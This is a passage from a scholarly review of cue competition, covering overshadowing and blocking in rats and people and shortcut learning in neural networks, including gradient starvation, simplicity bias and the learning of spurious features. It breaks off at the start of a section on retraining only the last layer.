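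*Covariation in conditioned response strength between stimuli trained in compound* (Matzel, Shuster and Miller, 1987) reported an almost complete recovery. The experimenters trained 24 thirsty rats in three groups. Two groups heard a ten-second tone, saw a flashing light during its last five seconds, and then received a shock. The third group received the light and shock without the tone, and heard the tone separately without shock. After eight pairings, one of the tone-and-light groups heard the tone alone 48 times over four days. The experimenters then turned on the light while each rat was drinking and timed its next 25 licks, because a frightened rat takes longer.

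The rats trained with both cues feared the light less than those trained with the light alone, so the tone had overshadowed it. But the rats that had been through tone extinction feared the light as much as those trained with the light alone. They had received no further shocks and hadn't seen the light since the original training, so the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that their fear of it should not have changed.

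The rats in the group without extinction spent the same four days in the chambers with neither tone nor light, and their fear of the light, the losing cue, stayed low. For that fear to increase, rats had to hear the tone without a shock, not just go without the tone.

Recovery from blocking took far more extinction trials. Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller's *Recovery from blocking achieved by extinguishing the blocking CS* (1999) found that 200 trials weakened blocking when training had mixed trials of the winning cue alone with trials of both cues. (A CS, or conditioned stimulus, is a trained cue.) When the winning cue had been trained first, as in Kamin's experiment, 200 trials did not weaken blocking, but 800 did. Kamin's 12 extinction trials may therefore have been too few. In the last experiment, recovery was specific to the cue that had been trained with the extinguished one. This is some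 evidence that the learner next uses the cue trained alongside the removed one, rather than weak cues in general.

Peter Holland found no recovery in seven experiments published the same year. He trained rats with food and varied the designs, the cues, and the amounts of training and extinction. After he extinguished the winning cue, the response to the blocked or overshadowed cue either stayed the same or fell.

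Rats learning to avoid a flavour don't show the recovery either. Schachtman, Kasprow and colleagues (1992), in *Extinction of the overshadowing CS after overshadowing in conditioned taste aversion*, gave rats one flavour, a second one 40 minutes later, and then an injection that made them ill. The second flavour overshadowed the first. Some rats then drank the second flavour on five days without becoming ill, and their intake of it rose from 1.7 to 11 millilitres, about the same as in rats that had never associated it with illness. They drank no less of the first flavour than rats that hadn't had those five days. Four rounds of conditioning instead of one gave the same result, and so did a third experiment designed to weaken the association with the first flavour.

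In two further experiments, the rats drank both flavours at once during conditioning. Extinguishing one then made them less averse to the other, which is the opposite of recovery. This is probably because animals also associate cues with each other. If one flavour reminds a rat of another that has turned out to be safe, it may seem safer too. Experiments with people suggest that this effect is stronger when the cues are similar, and that recovery is stronger when they are distinct.

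Schachtman had worked on the positive experiment of 1985, so a difference between rival laboratories can't easily explain the conflicting results. Most of the successes come from rats that learned to fear a shock, while the failures above come mainly from experiments that used food or illness. Recovery might therefore depend on the kind of outcome, but the procedures also differed in other ways, including the timing of the cues and the number of trials. Recovery does occur, but it can't be safely predicted in general.

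### Learned but not expressed

The comparator hypothesis, which Ralph Miller and his colleagues developed, explains recovery by separating what an animal learns from what it does. Blaisdell, Denniston and Miller (2001) describe it as a rule for responding. An animal associates each cue with the outcome, even when a stronger cue is present, and with the other cues. When the light comes on later, it evokes the memory of the shock both directly and through the tone. The rat responds to the light only to the extent that the direct prediction of shock is stronger than the one through the tone.

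On this account, overshadowing happens at the test. The rat has learned that the light goes with shock, but it responds little to the light because the tone predicts shock so well by comparison. Extinguishing the tone weakens the tone's association with shock, so the rat responds to the light at once. Merely leaving the tone out changes neither association, so the response to the light stays weak.

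This doesn't fit neatly into unmasking, growth or discovery. In unmasking, the learner was already using the next cue. Here the rat has learned about the light but starts using it only after the extinction, without any further pairing of light and shock. Tests would show the rat relying on the light a little before the extinction and a lot afterwards, and an experimenter who knew only those results could easily conclude that the rat had learned something new.

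Other experiments suggest hidden learning too. In *Reminder-induced recovery of associations to an overshadowed stimulus*, Kasprow, Cacheiro and colleagues report that rats feared an overshadowed light more after seeing it briefly in a different place from where they were trained. Because this reminder included no shock, the rats had probably learned to associate the light with shock during the original training.

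Denniston, Savastano and colleagues (2003), in *Cue competition as a retrieval deficit*, tested whether a losing cue could make rats fear another cue. Normally, if a rat fears a light, pairing a neutral cue with the light makes the neutral cue frightening as well. An overshadowed cue had this effect only if the experimenters had first extinguished the cue that overshadowed it. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can explain the failure alone, because it treats the losing cue as weak. It has more difficulty explaining why the losing cue gains this ability after training in which it never appears.

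Kamin's results are evidence against hidden learning. If the rats trained with the light and the quiet noise had learned about the noise without showing it, they might have been expected to learn faster once he trained them on the noise alone, but they didn't. A defender of the comparator hypothesis could answer that the light was still a strong signal for shock and kept suppressing the response to the noise. The suppression would have to last through the new training, even though the noise now came without the light.

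The simplest form of the hypothesis also implies that strengthening one cue after training will weaken the response to its companion. Matzel and colleagues tested this in their second experiment by training rats with a tone and a light, then pairing the light alone with shock eight more times. The rats' fear of the tone did not fall, and a third experiment in which the two cues started together gave the same result. So the response to one cue grew stronger when the other was extinguished, but did not weaken when the other was trained further.

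### Revising a cue that isn't there

People do make the revision that those rats did not. In 1985 David Shanks asked people to play a computer game in which they fired shells at tanks crossing a minefield, so either a shell or a mine could blow up a tank. Players who later watched tanks blow up when no shells had been fired lowered their estimate of how effective the shells were, even though the new evidence was only that mines could have done the damage. This is backward blocking, which Qiao looked for in attention layers. Kamin's rats in the fifth row of the table also showed weaker fear of the light, but his control groups led him to attribute this to the four days that had passed before the test.

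Linda Van Hamme and Edward Wasserman altered the Rescorla-Wagner rule in 1994 so it could produce such revisions. In their version, a cue that the learner expects but doesn't find has negative salience, so its strength moves in the opposite direction from that of the cue that is present.

In the earlier three-cue example, A, B and C ended training at 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. Suppose that B and C have saliences of −0.1 and −0.05 when absent, half their usual size with the sign reversed. Now A appears alone without the outcome. The first error is −0.57, so with a learning rate of 0.5, A loses 0.11 and B gains 0.03. By the time A has fallen to zero, B has risen to 0.43 and C to 0.21. If A instead appears alone with the full outcome until it reaches 1, B falls to 0.18 and C to 0.09.

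The altered rule therefore produces both recovery and backward blocking, though not the lopsided result that Matzel and colleagues found. Its forecast for the next cue is much the same, with B still twice as strong as C. If training with the outcome resumes without A, B and C end at 0.67 and 0.33, as under the original rule. The learner has less left to learn, however, so extinguishing A would speed up the substitution without changing the final ranking.

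The comparator hypothesis and the altered rule both predict recovery, so recovery alone can't show which is right. Under the altered rule, B's association with the outcome was weak and grew stronger only after the winning cue was removed, whereas under the comparator hypothesis that association was there all along.

### Learning to ignore the loser

Attention theories such as Mackintosh's predict that the learner will be slow to learn about the losing cue later, because it has stopped attending to it. In 2000, John Kruschke and Nathaniel Blair reported evidence for this in people, who were slow to learn about a previously blocked cue, as if they had learned to ignore it. In *Blocking in Rabbit Eyeblink Conditioning Is Not Due to Learned Inattention*, Allen, Padilla and Gluck (2002) blocked a light with a tone and later trained the light by itself. The rabbits did not show the delay that inattention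 should produce, which favours an explanation based on prediction error.

One of Kamin's comparisons bears on the same point, although he made it for another reason. The blocked rats saw the light with the noise on eight trials, while the third group in that experiment saw it only once and had seven more trials of noise alone. If rats were learning to ignore a useless light, the seven extra trials with it should have made the blocked rats slower to learn when the light alone was later paired with shock. The two groups learned at practically the same rate. Inattention could still explain this if the blocked rats had stopped attending to the light by the end of the first trial, or if they learned just enough on the later trials to make up for their inattention.

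Another of his experiments fits the Rescorla-Wagner rule less well. Some rats first had 16 trials of noise paired with shock. All the rats then had 16 trials that alternated between noise with light, which was followed by shock, and noise alone, which was not. Only the light distinguished the two kinds of trial. Rats without the earlier noise training learned the difference well and scored 0.13 when tested with the light. Rats with that training showed no sign of telling the trials apart and no fear of the light. They behaved as though the noise was now followed by shock only some of the time.

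Under the rule, the rats should have learned something about the light. If each cue removes 30% of the error on every trial, the light reaches a strength of about 0.6 after eight trials of each kind. A lower learning rate on trials without shock would reduce this, but not to zero. In effect, the training broke the old cue's correlation with the outcome while offering a better cue, but it came too late to have any effect on these rats within 16 trials.

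### When a trusted cue fails in company

An attempt to remove a cue can also weaken the wrong one. Kamin trained two groups of rats to fear the noise and then stopped the shocks. One group kept hearing the noise alone, and the other heard it with a new light. After eight trials without shock, the ratios were 0.33 for the noise alone and 0.41 for the noise with the light (a lower ratio means more fear), so both groups had lost much of their fear. On the next trial, both groups heard the noise alone. The first group stayed at 0.33, but the second dropped to 0.17, so much of its fear had returned. The rats in the second group had partly learned that the combination was safe, and the light had protected the noise from extinction.

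The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts this kind of protection. The light takes on a negative strength, as in the procedure for superconditioning, so the noise loses less strength than it would have alone. Removing the light also removes its negative contribution.

People seem to attribute even more of the missing outcome to the cue they are less sure about. In *Theory protection*, Spicer, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) taught participants that cue A produced an outcome, then presented A together with B, a cue about which they were less sure, and withheld the outcome. The rule predicts equal changes in both cues if they are equally salient. In all four experiments, participants learned more about B, even though A alone had been the more mistaken predictor.

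*Theory protection* proposes that people keep the beliefs they are confident in and revise the others. If so, people can keep trusting their most trusted cue despite considerable contrary evidence, as long as they can blame something less familiar. Which cue they use next would then depend partly on confidence, which the original rule doesn't represent.

### How reliable is blocking?

These disputes assume that a strong cue weakens learning about other cues presented with it. In *Overshadowing, but not relative validity, between the elements of an outcome*, Quigley and Haselgrove (2023) cite evidence of blocking in honeybees, goldfish, rats and people, in tasks ranging from fear and taste learning to finding a location. Kamin called the effect robust and easy to reproduce.

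In *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (2016), Maes, Boddez and colleagues reported 15 experiments with rodents that failed to reproduce blocking. They argued that blocking depends heavily on the details of the procedure and that journals' preference for positive results may have made it look more dependable than it is, but they did not deny that it exists.

Fabian Soto replied in 2018 that learning theory could have predicted the failures. Ten of the 15 experiments used two cues from the same sense, such as two sounds, and he argued that blocking should be weak or absent in that case. Similar cues share features, so an animal trained on one will respond somewhat to the other, which can hide the lack of new learning about the second cue. The original team rejected this argument on theoretical, empirical and statistical grounds in Maes, Krypotos and Boddez's *Failures to replicate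 blocking are surprising*, and asked for experiments that would establish when blocking occurs. Soto's point could explain some of the failures, but the other five experiments used cues from different senses and still found no blocking.

Overshadowing can also fade with long training. In one experiment, rats were trained with a tone and a light together, then tested with each alone, without the outcome. After 50 or 250 conditioning trials, they kept responding to the tone but soon stopped responding to the light. After 1,250 trials, they responded to the light as much as to the tone. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot produce this late rise, because by then no prediction error remains. Long training on a winning cue may therefore leave a losing cue stronger than the rule implies.

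Blocking in rats also depends on more than prediction error. Beckers, Miller and colleagues found in *Reasoning Rats* that it is affected by whether a causal inference would be justified. A reasoner who knows that A causes an outcome, and then sees A and B together followed by the same outcome, can conclude that B does nothing only if B's effect would have been visible on top of A's. If the outcome was already as large as it could get, the reasoner can't tell whether B has an effect.

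In people, deliberate reasoning may account for much of the effect. In *Cue Competition and Incidental Learning* (2019), Schmidt and De Houwer tested what happens when participants have no reason to think about the cues. Participants pressed a key for the colour of whatever appeared on the screen. In the first study, of 139 people, some saw a word inside a shape, and others saw only words or only shapes. Each item appeared in one particular colour 80% of the time. People answer faster when an item has its usual colour, often without being aware of the pattern, and the difference in speed measures what they have learned.

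Participants who trained on words and shapes together showed no sign of overshadowing when they later saw either alone. In a second study, participants learned as much about blocked cues as about the cues that should have blocked them. When participants were told to learn which items went with which colours, both overshadowing and blocking appeared. Schmidt and De Houwer conclude that people still learn about the losing cues, but that conscious decisions keep that knowledge from affecting their answers.

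If that is right, some of the human evidence fits the Rescorla-Wagner rule only by coincidence. People who reason that A already explains the outcome reach the same answer as a learner that divides up a shared prediction error, but the two may behave differently when A is discredited. The people can immediately reconsider what they know about B, while a learner that stored nothing about B would have to start collecting evidence.

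The three accounts agree about a losing cue B as long as its winning companion A is simply absent. They differ once the experimenter extinguishes A or starts to train B:

| Account | A is absent | A appears without its outcome | B then appears alone with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescorla-Wagner rule | B stays weak | B stays weak | B grows at the normal rate |
| Comparator hypothesis | B stays weak | The response to B appears at once | B builds on an association that already exists |
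| Learned inattention | B stays weak | B stays weak | B grows slowly at first |

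## How neural networks rank competing cues

The Rescorla-Wagner rule can predict which cue a learner will use next only if it is given a salience for each cue. In the one-layer bird network, salience came from the cue's size. A deep network has to extract most of its cues from raw pixels or words, so a cue's size in the input doesn't determine how fast the network learns it. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several quantities that could serve as salience. Their experiments mostly show which cue a network relies on, and only a few then remove that cue.

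### Gradient starvation

Most image classifiers use the logistic loss, also called cross-entropy. The network's score for a picture is converted into a probability for each class, and the size of each gradient step is proportional to 1 minus the probability of the right class. This difference is 0.5 at a score of zero. If the lake alone has pushed a waterbird's score to 5, the probability is 0.993 and the difference is less than 0.007. The network then learns about webbed feet from that picture 75 times more slowly than it did at the start.

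*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) illustrates what it calls gradient starvation with a class in which every member has one feature and only some also have another. The network learns the rarer feature slowly because the common one has already removed most of the error.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) showed that a small change in the data can cause the effect. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When they moved the crescents slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between them, the network used only the horizontal position. Neither longer training nor the usual regularisation methods restored the curved boundary.

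They also proved a version of this for very wide networks, whose scores are close to linear in the weights. In these networks, a feature is a direction in which the weights can move, and its strength is how much moving that way changes the scores on the training examples. If two features affect the same examples, increasing the strength of the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

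This is close to overshadowing, since one cue reduces the error that would have strengthened another. But the logistic loss never reaches zero, so learning doesn't stop at a fixed total. Suppose the earlier cues A, B and C, with saliences of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, have a combined score of 5 when the trainers delete A. In a one-layer network, B and C still contribute 2.1, which gives the right answer a probability of about 0.9, whereas under squared error the prediction fell from 1 to 0.43. A classifier can therefore lose its main cue and still answer correctly, which leaves little error to strengthen B and C.

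The logistic loss also makes features compete that squared error would keep apart. With squared error, a linearised network learns separate directions independently of one another. (Cues that always appear together, like A, B and C, share a single direction, so they compete under either loss.)

Starvation is severe only when the dominant cue fits nearly every example. Severe starvation doesn't occur in Alavi's logistic model because each cue is wrong on some pictures, independently of the others, so some error always remains. A near-perfect proxy should therefore suppress competing cues more than a mediocre one does.

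Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy is spectral decoupling, which penalises the square of the network's scores. This stops the winning cue from driving the error towards zero. They tested it by training a network to sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. The digit's colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the test. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so even a network that recognised every digit would score only 75%. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty.

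The penalised network still relied on colour. On blank coloured images it followed the colour as consistently as the ordinary network did, but it was less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present. The gain is somewhat inflated, because Pezeshki and colleagues used the test pictures to choose the size of the penalty. It does show that the ordinary network underused shape because learning colour had starved shape of gradient, not because shape was too hard to learn. But shape was the only other cue they had built into the pictures, and if there had been a second proxy, the same penalty might have strengthened that instead.

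### Simplicity bias

Strength in this sense is hard to tell in advance because it has to be calculated for a particular network and dataset. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) looked for a property of the cue itself. Each of their examples consisted of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to determine the label. For one number, positive values meant one class and negative values the other. For the other 49, the classes alternated along the line in five bands, which the paper calls a "slab" pattern. They measured a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes, which is one for the first number and four for each of the others.

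Networks of several types relied on the simple number alone. Shuffling it between examples reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 slab numbers together had no effect. The result was the same with 249 slab numbers. Networks trained on data without the simple number reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, so the slabs weren't too difficult to learn.

The same happened with pictures made of a handwritten digit (zero or one) stacked on a photograph of a car or truck. Four large image networks used only the digit, though one reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

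In another dataset, networks relied more on one five-band number than on many seven-band numbers. Together with the first result, this suggests that networks use the simple number first, then five-band numbers, then seven-band numbers. This order predicts that a network that can't use the simple number will use a five-band one next. Each of Shah and colleagues' synthetic datasets contained at most two levels of complexity, so none tested this prediction directly.

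The losing cues ended up far weaker than they would under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which divides strength in proportion to salience. In a simplified version with *d* inputs and one hidden layer, Shah and colleagues proved that the weights on the simple input end up roughly the square root of *d* times as large as those on a three-band input. The weights on the three-band input hardly move from their random starting values.

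The networks also relied on the simple number when it was less reliable than the seven-band numbers. When the simple number could predict only 95% of labels and the seven-band numbers could predict all of them, the networks still used the simple number and scored about 95% on new examples. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the reliable cues would eventually have overtaken it. But the networks scored between 98% and 99.9% on their training examples, so they had fitted most of the cases that the simple number got wrong, presumably by memorising them. Memorisation removes the errors that should have led the networks to use the seven-band numbers, and the Rescorla-Wagner rule includes no such process.

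Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later defined the bias rigorously for networks with one hidden layer, in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extended proofs of the bias to data that no straight line can separate. In the networks it covers, a small set of hidden units, clustered in a few directions, comes to determine the output, however many units the network has.

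### Predictivity and availability

A network can prefer a cue because it is reliable or because it is easy to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that Pezeshki and colleagues' concept of "strength" combines the two. They call a cue's reliability its "predictivity" and its ease of extraction its "availability", and they designed data in which each could vary independently.

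Every example starts with two numbers, one for the core (intended) feature and one for a shortcut. The sign of the core number matches the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matches it equally often or less. The experimenters then spread each number over 100 inputs along a random direction and multiplied the shortcut's part by a chosen factor. In other experiments, they passed a number through layers of random nonlinear steps to make it less available. They knew how they had generated the data, so they could calculate how much an ideal classifier would rely on each number. A network's shortcut bias is how much more it relies on the shortcut than the ideal classifier would.

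When the two numbers were equally predictive, networks preferred the amplified one. With an amplification factor of 64, they relied too much on a shortcut that was right only 85% of the time, and deeper networks relied on it more. Linear models showed little bias.

This result is consistent with the bird example, where a linear network learned mostly from the largest cue. The cues in that example always appeared together, so their sizes determined how much the network learned from each. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the two numbers often indicate different answers, so one set of weights is best, and a linear model can compensate for a larger cue by giving it a smaller weight. Availability therefore affects a linear model when the data don't determine which cue to use or when training stops early, but it can affect a network with a hidden layer even when the other cue is more predictive.

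Hermann and colleagues explain the difference with a theory of very wide two-layer networks. With linear hidden units, the network can learn only one pattern from these data, a weighted sum, so changing a cue's availability rescales the output without changing how the network classifies the examples. ReLU units add a second, curved pattern. Changing a cue's availability then alters the mixture of the two patterns, which changes the classification.

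For two cues, the theory reduces to a comparison of

availability × class separation

where class separation is the distance of a class's average from the boundary, and grows with predictivity. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a separation of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has 1.04. The less reliable cue therefore comes out ahead once its availability is more than 1.24 times greater. This is the nearest thing in these accounts to a formula for salience. It depends on tightly clustered classes and an approximation to the ReLU, though, and it gives the direction of the bias, not its size.

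Measuring availability in a real network is harder. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose when the experimenters made the shortcut more predictive, so the measure did not fully separate availability from predictiveness. In the waterbird photographs, the same measure detected a shortcut that the network learned before it learned to recognize the birds, but missed one that it learned later. This failure matters for forecasting the next proxy, because the shortcut learned later is a natural candidate.

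### Which solutions are most common

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared more than two cues at once, then removed the one the network preferred. The study adapted a card-sorting test that psychologists use to see whether people can change the rule they sort by. In one set of training pictures, a shape's colour, size, form and orientation each identified its class perfectly. At test, the cues pointed to different classes, so the network's answer showed which cue it was using.

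A plain feedforward network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, each trained ten times, all classified almost entirely by colour. The feedforward network and the transformer did no better than chance on the other cues, while ResNet20 also used size, shape and orientation somewhat, in decreasing order. On photographs of faces, all three relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age.

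Removing the cue that networks relied on most left the order of the others unchanged. Without colour as a cue, networks relied most on size, and without ethnicity, on gender. This is what we would expect if each cue had a fixed salience. But Scimeca and colleagues trained new networks on data in which the removed cue no longer predicted the class, so the result doesn't show what a network that already relies on colour would do next.

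Ethnicity, gender and age together did not fully explain how well the networks classified the faces, so the networks were probably using another cue that nobody had labelled. A forecast of which proxy a network will use next cannot rank a cue that the forecaster has not listed.

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the order to the number of weight settings that implement each cue. Earlier work had found that a network with randomly chosen weights is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one. The upper limit on a function's probability falls exponentially with its complexity, defined as the length of its shortest description. Nobody can compute that length exactly, so Scimeca and colleagues instead used the number of parameters a ResNet20 needed to memorise each cue.

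They also measured how far they could disturb the weights of a network that used a given cue before retraining made it use a different one. This distance estimates the size of the cue's basin of attraction, the region of starting weights from which training produces a network that uses that cue.

| Cue | Preference in ResNet20 | Parameters needed | Rank by basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1,200 | 1 |
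| Size | 2 | 4,600 | 3 |
| Form | 3 | 17,600 | 2 |
| Orientation | 4 | more than 273,000 | 4 |

The parameter counts match the order of preference, but the basins put the cues of size and form in the opposite order. The two measures therefore predict different cues after colour, and the removal experiment supports the prediction from the parameter counts.

The cue a network uses depends on where the network starts, as well as on how many weight settings use each cue. Scimeca and colleagues' networks that started near a solution based on form kept using form, although colour predicted the class equally well and far more weight settings used it. They moved to colour only after a large disturbance. Similarly, cue C in the Rescorla-Wagner example kept its lead over the more salient B because of C's separate early training.

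### The order in which features appear

Newer theories track how a network's use of cues changes during training, and some also cover the period before it uses any cue. Rubruck and Bauer (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that networks begin by ignoring the input and matching the frequencies of the labels, and that people do something similar. If 75% of the training pictures show waterbirds, the network first gives every picture about a 75% chance of showing one.

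LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a model in which a simple shortcut competes with an intended feature that requires combining two inputs. Each input is either +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two inputs are the same or different, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR), and neither input predicts the label by itself. The third input is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. This λ is unrelated to the λ in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which stands for the outcome. The remaining inputs are noise.

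They proved how a two-layer ReLU network learns from such data:

1. In a brief opening phase, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut comes to agree in sign with the unit's effect on the output.
2. The weights on the shortcut and on the XOR feature then both grow like compound interest. The shortcut also gets a constant push, which is larger than the XOR feature's by about the square root of the number of inputs.
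3. Once the shortcut classifies most examples confidently, little error remains. The growth of the XOR feature then slows exponentially as the network becomes more confident.

If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the network still relies on it after training that would have been long enough to learn XOR without the shortcut. Accuracy is then close to 100% on ordinary examples and close to zero on the exceptions.

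Compound growth may explain why losing cues end up so much weaker in neural networks than they would under the Rescorla-Wagner rule. If cues B and C start at the same tiny strength and B grows at twice C's percentage rate, C will have grown only tenfold by the time B has grown 100-fold. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a B with twice C's salience would become only twice as strong as C.

With more exceptions, the intended feature can recover. In simulations with 100 inputs, the XOR feature emerged after about 500 steps, in different hidden units from those that carried the shortcut. The shortcut weakened but didn't disappear. For an idealised network with one hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar derived the rate at which the XOR feature grows once the shortcut has settled:

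2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ)

This is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are. From a starting weight of 0.01, the XOR feature therefore takes almost five times as long to overtake the shortcut when only 1% are exceptions. Partly balancing a dataset could help a network reach the intended feature much sooner. But the proof covers only one shortcut and one intended feature, so it doesn't rank several proxies that could replace the first.

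How much data the network has may matter too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels. Using a cue costs

bits to describe the cue's rule + number of examples × wasted bits per example

A simple cue takes fewer bits to describe but wastes more bits on each example. If one cue takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.1 bits per example, while another takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.01, the simple cue uses fewer bits in total until 10,000 examples, after which the complex one uses fewer.

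To test this, Marty and colleagues used digits with a coloured tint and a watermark from a bank of random patterns. They estimated each rule's description length from how slowly a network learned it in isolation. When colour was the rival cue, networks given more data switched from colour to the digit's shape, the intended feature. When the watermark was the rival, networks given more data switched from shape to the watermark, which was more predictive but took longer to learn. Across versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

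On this account, the next cue is the remaining one with the lowest total cost for the amount of data available. If trainers removed the colour from digits that also had watermarks, a network would use the shape next if it had little data and the watermark if it had plenty. A forecast based on salience alone would be the same in both cases. The theory assumes that a network uses one kind of cue at a time, but Marty and colleagues' own networks moved gradually from one to the next.

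### People and networks on the same task

People also start with simple rules. In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 87 people to classify cartoon bees by their wings, bodies and legs. Both people and small networks learned the bees that fitted a one-feature rule faster than those that broke it. The experimenters then hid one feature of each bee. They analysed 20 people who had mastered a version where any of the three features could have supplied the early rule. The features these people had relied on while learning predicted which ones they relied on after one was hidden. This is consistent with unmasking, since people fell back on cues they were already using.

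Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, matched people and networks more closely. They taught 207 people to sort eight cartoon bugs, six of which followed a one-feature rule and two of which were exceptions. For each person, they trained a network on the same 240 trials in the same order. When the order was random, people classified only 44% of the exceptions correctly in the first block, worse than guessing, because many were applying the rule to them. The networks showed a similar dip in accuracy on the exceptions. By the end, 44% of people and 41% of networks had learned the rule with its exceptions.

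When training started with the rule and gradually added the exceptions, those shares rose to 65% and 51%. When it started with many exceptions and withdrew them, the shares fell to 19% and 29%. The networks resemble people partly because the experimenters chose the networks' learning rate and internal noise to fit the human results.

Their second experiment is a better test because it kept those settings and changed the learners' history. Before the main task, 1,027 people and their partner networks sorted different bugs by either a one-feature rule or an XOR rule. When the main task was in random order, 42% of the people who had first learned a one-feature rule were using the rule with its exceptions by the last block, compared with 51% of those who had first learned XOR. When the exceptions were introduced gradually, the shares were 79% and 73%, so gradual introduction helped more after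 one-feature training. Earlier training on a different task thus affected which features people took up later, even though the main task was the same for everyone. The evidence for this comes from the interaction between pretraining and trial order, as pretraining had no significant effect on overall test accuracy.

### Where a single salience number fails

In the XOR task, the Rescorla-Wagner rule leaves both intended inputs with zero associative strength however long training lasts, because neither predicts the label alone. Treating the pair as an extra cue would correct the rule's prediction for an animal that already perceives the pair as a unit. But a network has to build that cue, and how fast it learns depends on how much of the cue it has already built. The cue's salience therefore differs at the start of training, once the shortcut is established, and after the shortcut is gone.

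When cues share hidden units, reducing a network's reliance on one can also reduce its reliance on another. Suppose one unit responds to both water and reeds, and the trainers balance the backgrounds so that water no longer predicts the bird. Training then lowers the unit's influence on the output, which weakens the network's reliance on reeds even if reeds still predict the bird. The next proxy might then be a less salient cue that has its own unit. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulated networks would be less prone to this effect because they kept the shortcut and the XOR feature in separate units.

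Sharing also changes how a learner's history affects later learning. Rubruck and colleagues found that their networks' hidden layers varied along little more than one dimension after one-feature pretraining, compared with almost three after XOR pretraining. When they repeated the study with fixed hidden layers, so that pretraining could change only the output weights, the type of pretraining no longer had an effect. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, by contrast, history affects learning only through starting strengths, which correspond to output weights.

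Rubruck and colleagues argue that a feature the network has discarded produces almost no activity in the hidden layer, so gradient descent has little to strengthen. In such a network, a losing cue would grow slowly after the winning cue was removed. This fits the theory of learned inattention but not the Rescorla-Wagner rule. They cite similar behaviour in people who had learned that colour was irrelevant and then didn't notice for hundreds of trials that it had become perfectly predictive.

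The evidence on whether architecture changes the ranking is mixed. Scimeca and colleagues found the same order in three very different kinds of network, at least for equally predictive cues. But Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks rely more on easily extracted cues, so a shallow and a deep network could rank the same two cues differently when one is more reliable and the other easier to extract. Tsoy compared four families of image networks on three datasets (*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, 2025) and found that shortcut learning was spread through the layers. Early layers mainly encoded the shortcut, and later ones mainly lost the intended features. The best place to intervene varied enough that Tsoy recommends tailoring methods to the dataset and architecture.

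Pretraining can also change the order. In Marty and colleagues' terms, a rule based on anatomy has a shorter description for a model that has already learned to recognise birds, so the model could adopt that rule from fewer examples. The same would apply to any complicated proxy it had met before. The length of training may matter too. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* hypothesises that training to a very small loss strengthens simplicity bias and makes a network harder to fine-tune. If that is right, a network that kept training long after its preferred proxy had fitted the data would be slow to replace that proxy, even with the intended feature.

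## Whether the losing cues have already been learned

A network can compute a cue in its hidden layers but barely use it. The last layer of a classifier is a weighted sum, like the one-layer network in the bird example, but its inputs are features the earlier layers extract. Some of those features may track webbed feet while the last layer gives them almost no weight. If lakes then stop predicting the label, training only has to adjust the last layer. In ResNet-50, a common image network, that layer has about 4,000 of more than 23 million weights when there are two classes. If no hidden unit responds to feet, the network has to learn to detect them first, which takes more data.

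Researchers usually look for unused cues with a probe. They freeze the network, record its activations on many inputs, and train a small, usually linear classifier to predict the cue from them. If the probe succeeds, the cue is decodable, but the network may not have learned it, because some cues pass through an untrained network's random weights more or less intact.

### Which unused cues stay decodable

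Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested how well shape, texture and colour could be decoded from image networks, using pictures in which they controlled all three. Even before training, all three were decodable above chance, colour best and texture worst. They then trained networks on labels that two of these properties predicted perfectly. One property always ended up much more decodable than the other, colour more than shape and shape more than texture, which was the same order as in the untrained networks.

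Training sometimes made the losing property harder to decode than it was from a network with random weights, as happened with shape in some layers when colour was the competing property. Overshadowing under the Rescorla-Wagner rule only slows a losing cue's gains, so it would not produce this loss. If Rubruck and colleagues are right about discarded features, a network that has suppressed shape should be slower to learn it later.

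Harder cues were less decodable in another experiment. Half of each input carried an easy feature that a weighted sum could extract, and the other half carried an XOR feature that was right 90% of the time. Networks preferred the easy feature even when it was right only 80% of the time. Probes could reliably decode the XOR feature only from networks that were using it, and more powerful nonlinear probes did little better. But a single input number from the XOR half could still be decoded with about 80% accuracy, so the networks had kept the inputs to the XOR feature without combining them.

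### Retraining only the last layer

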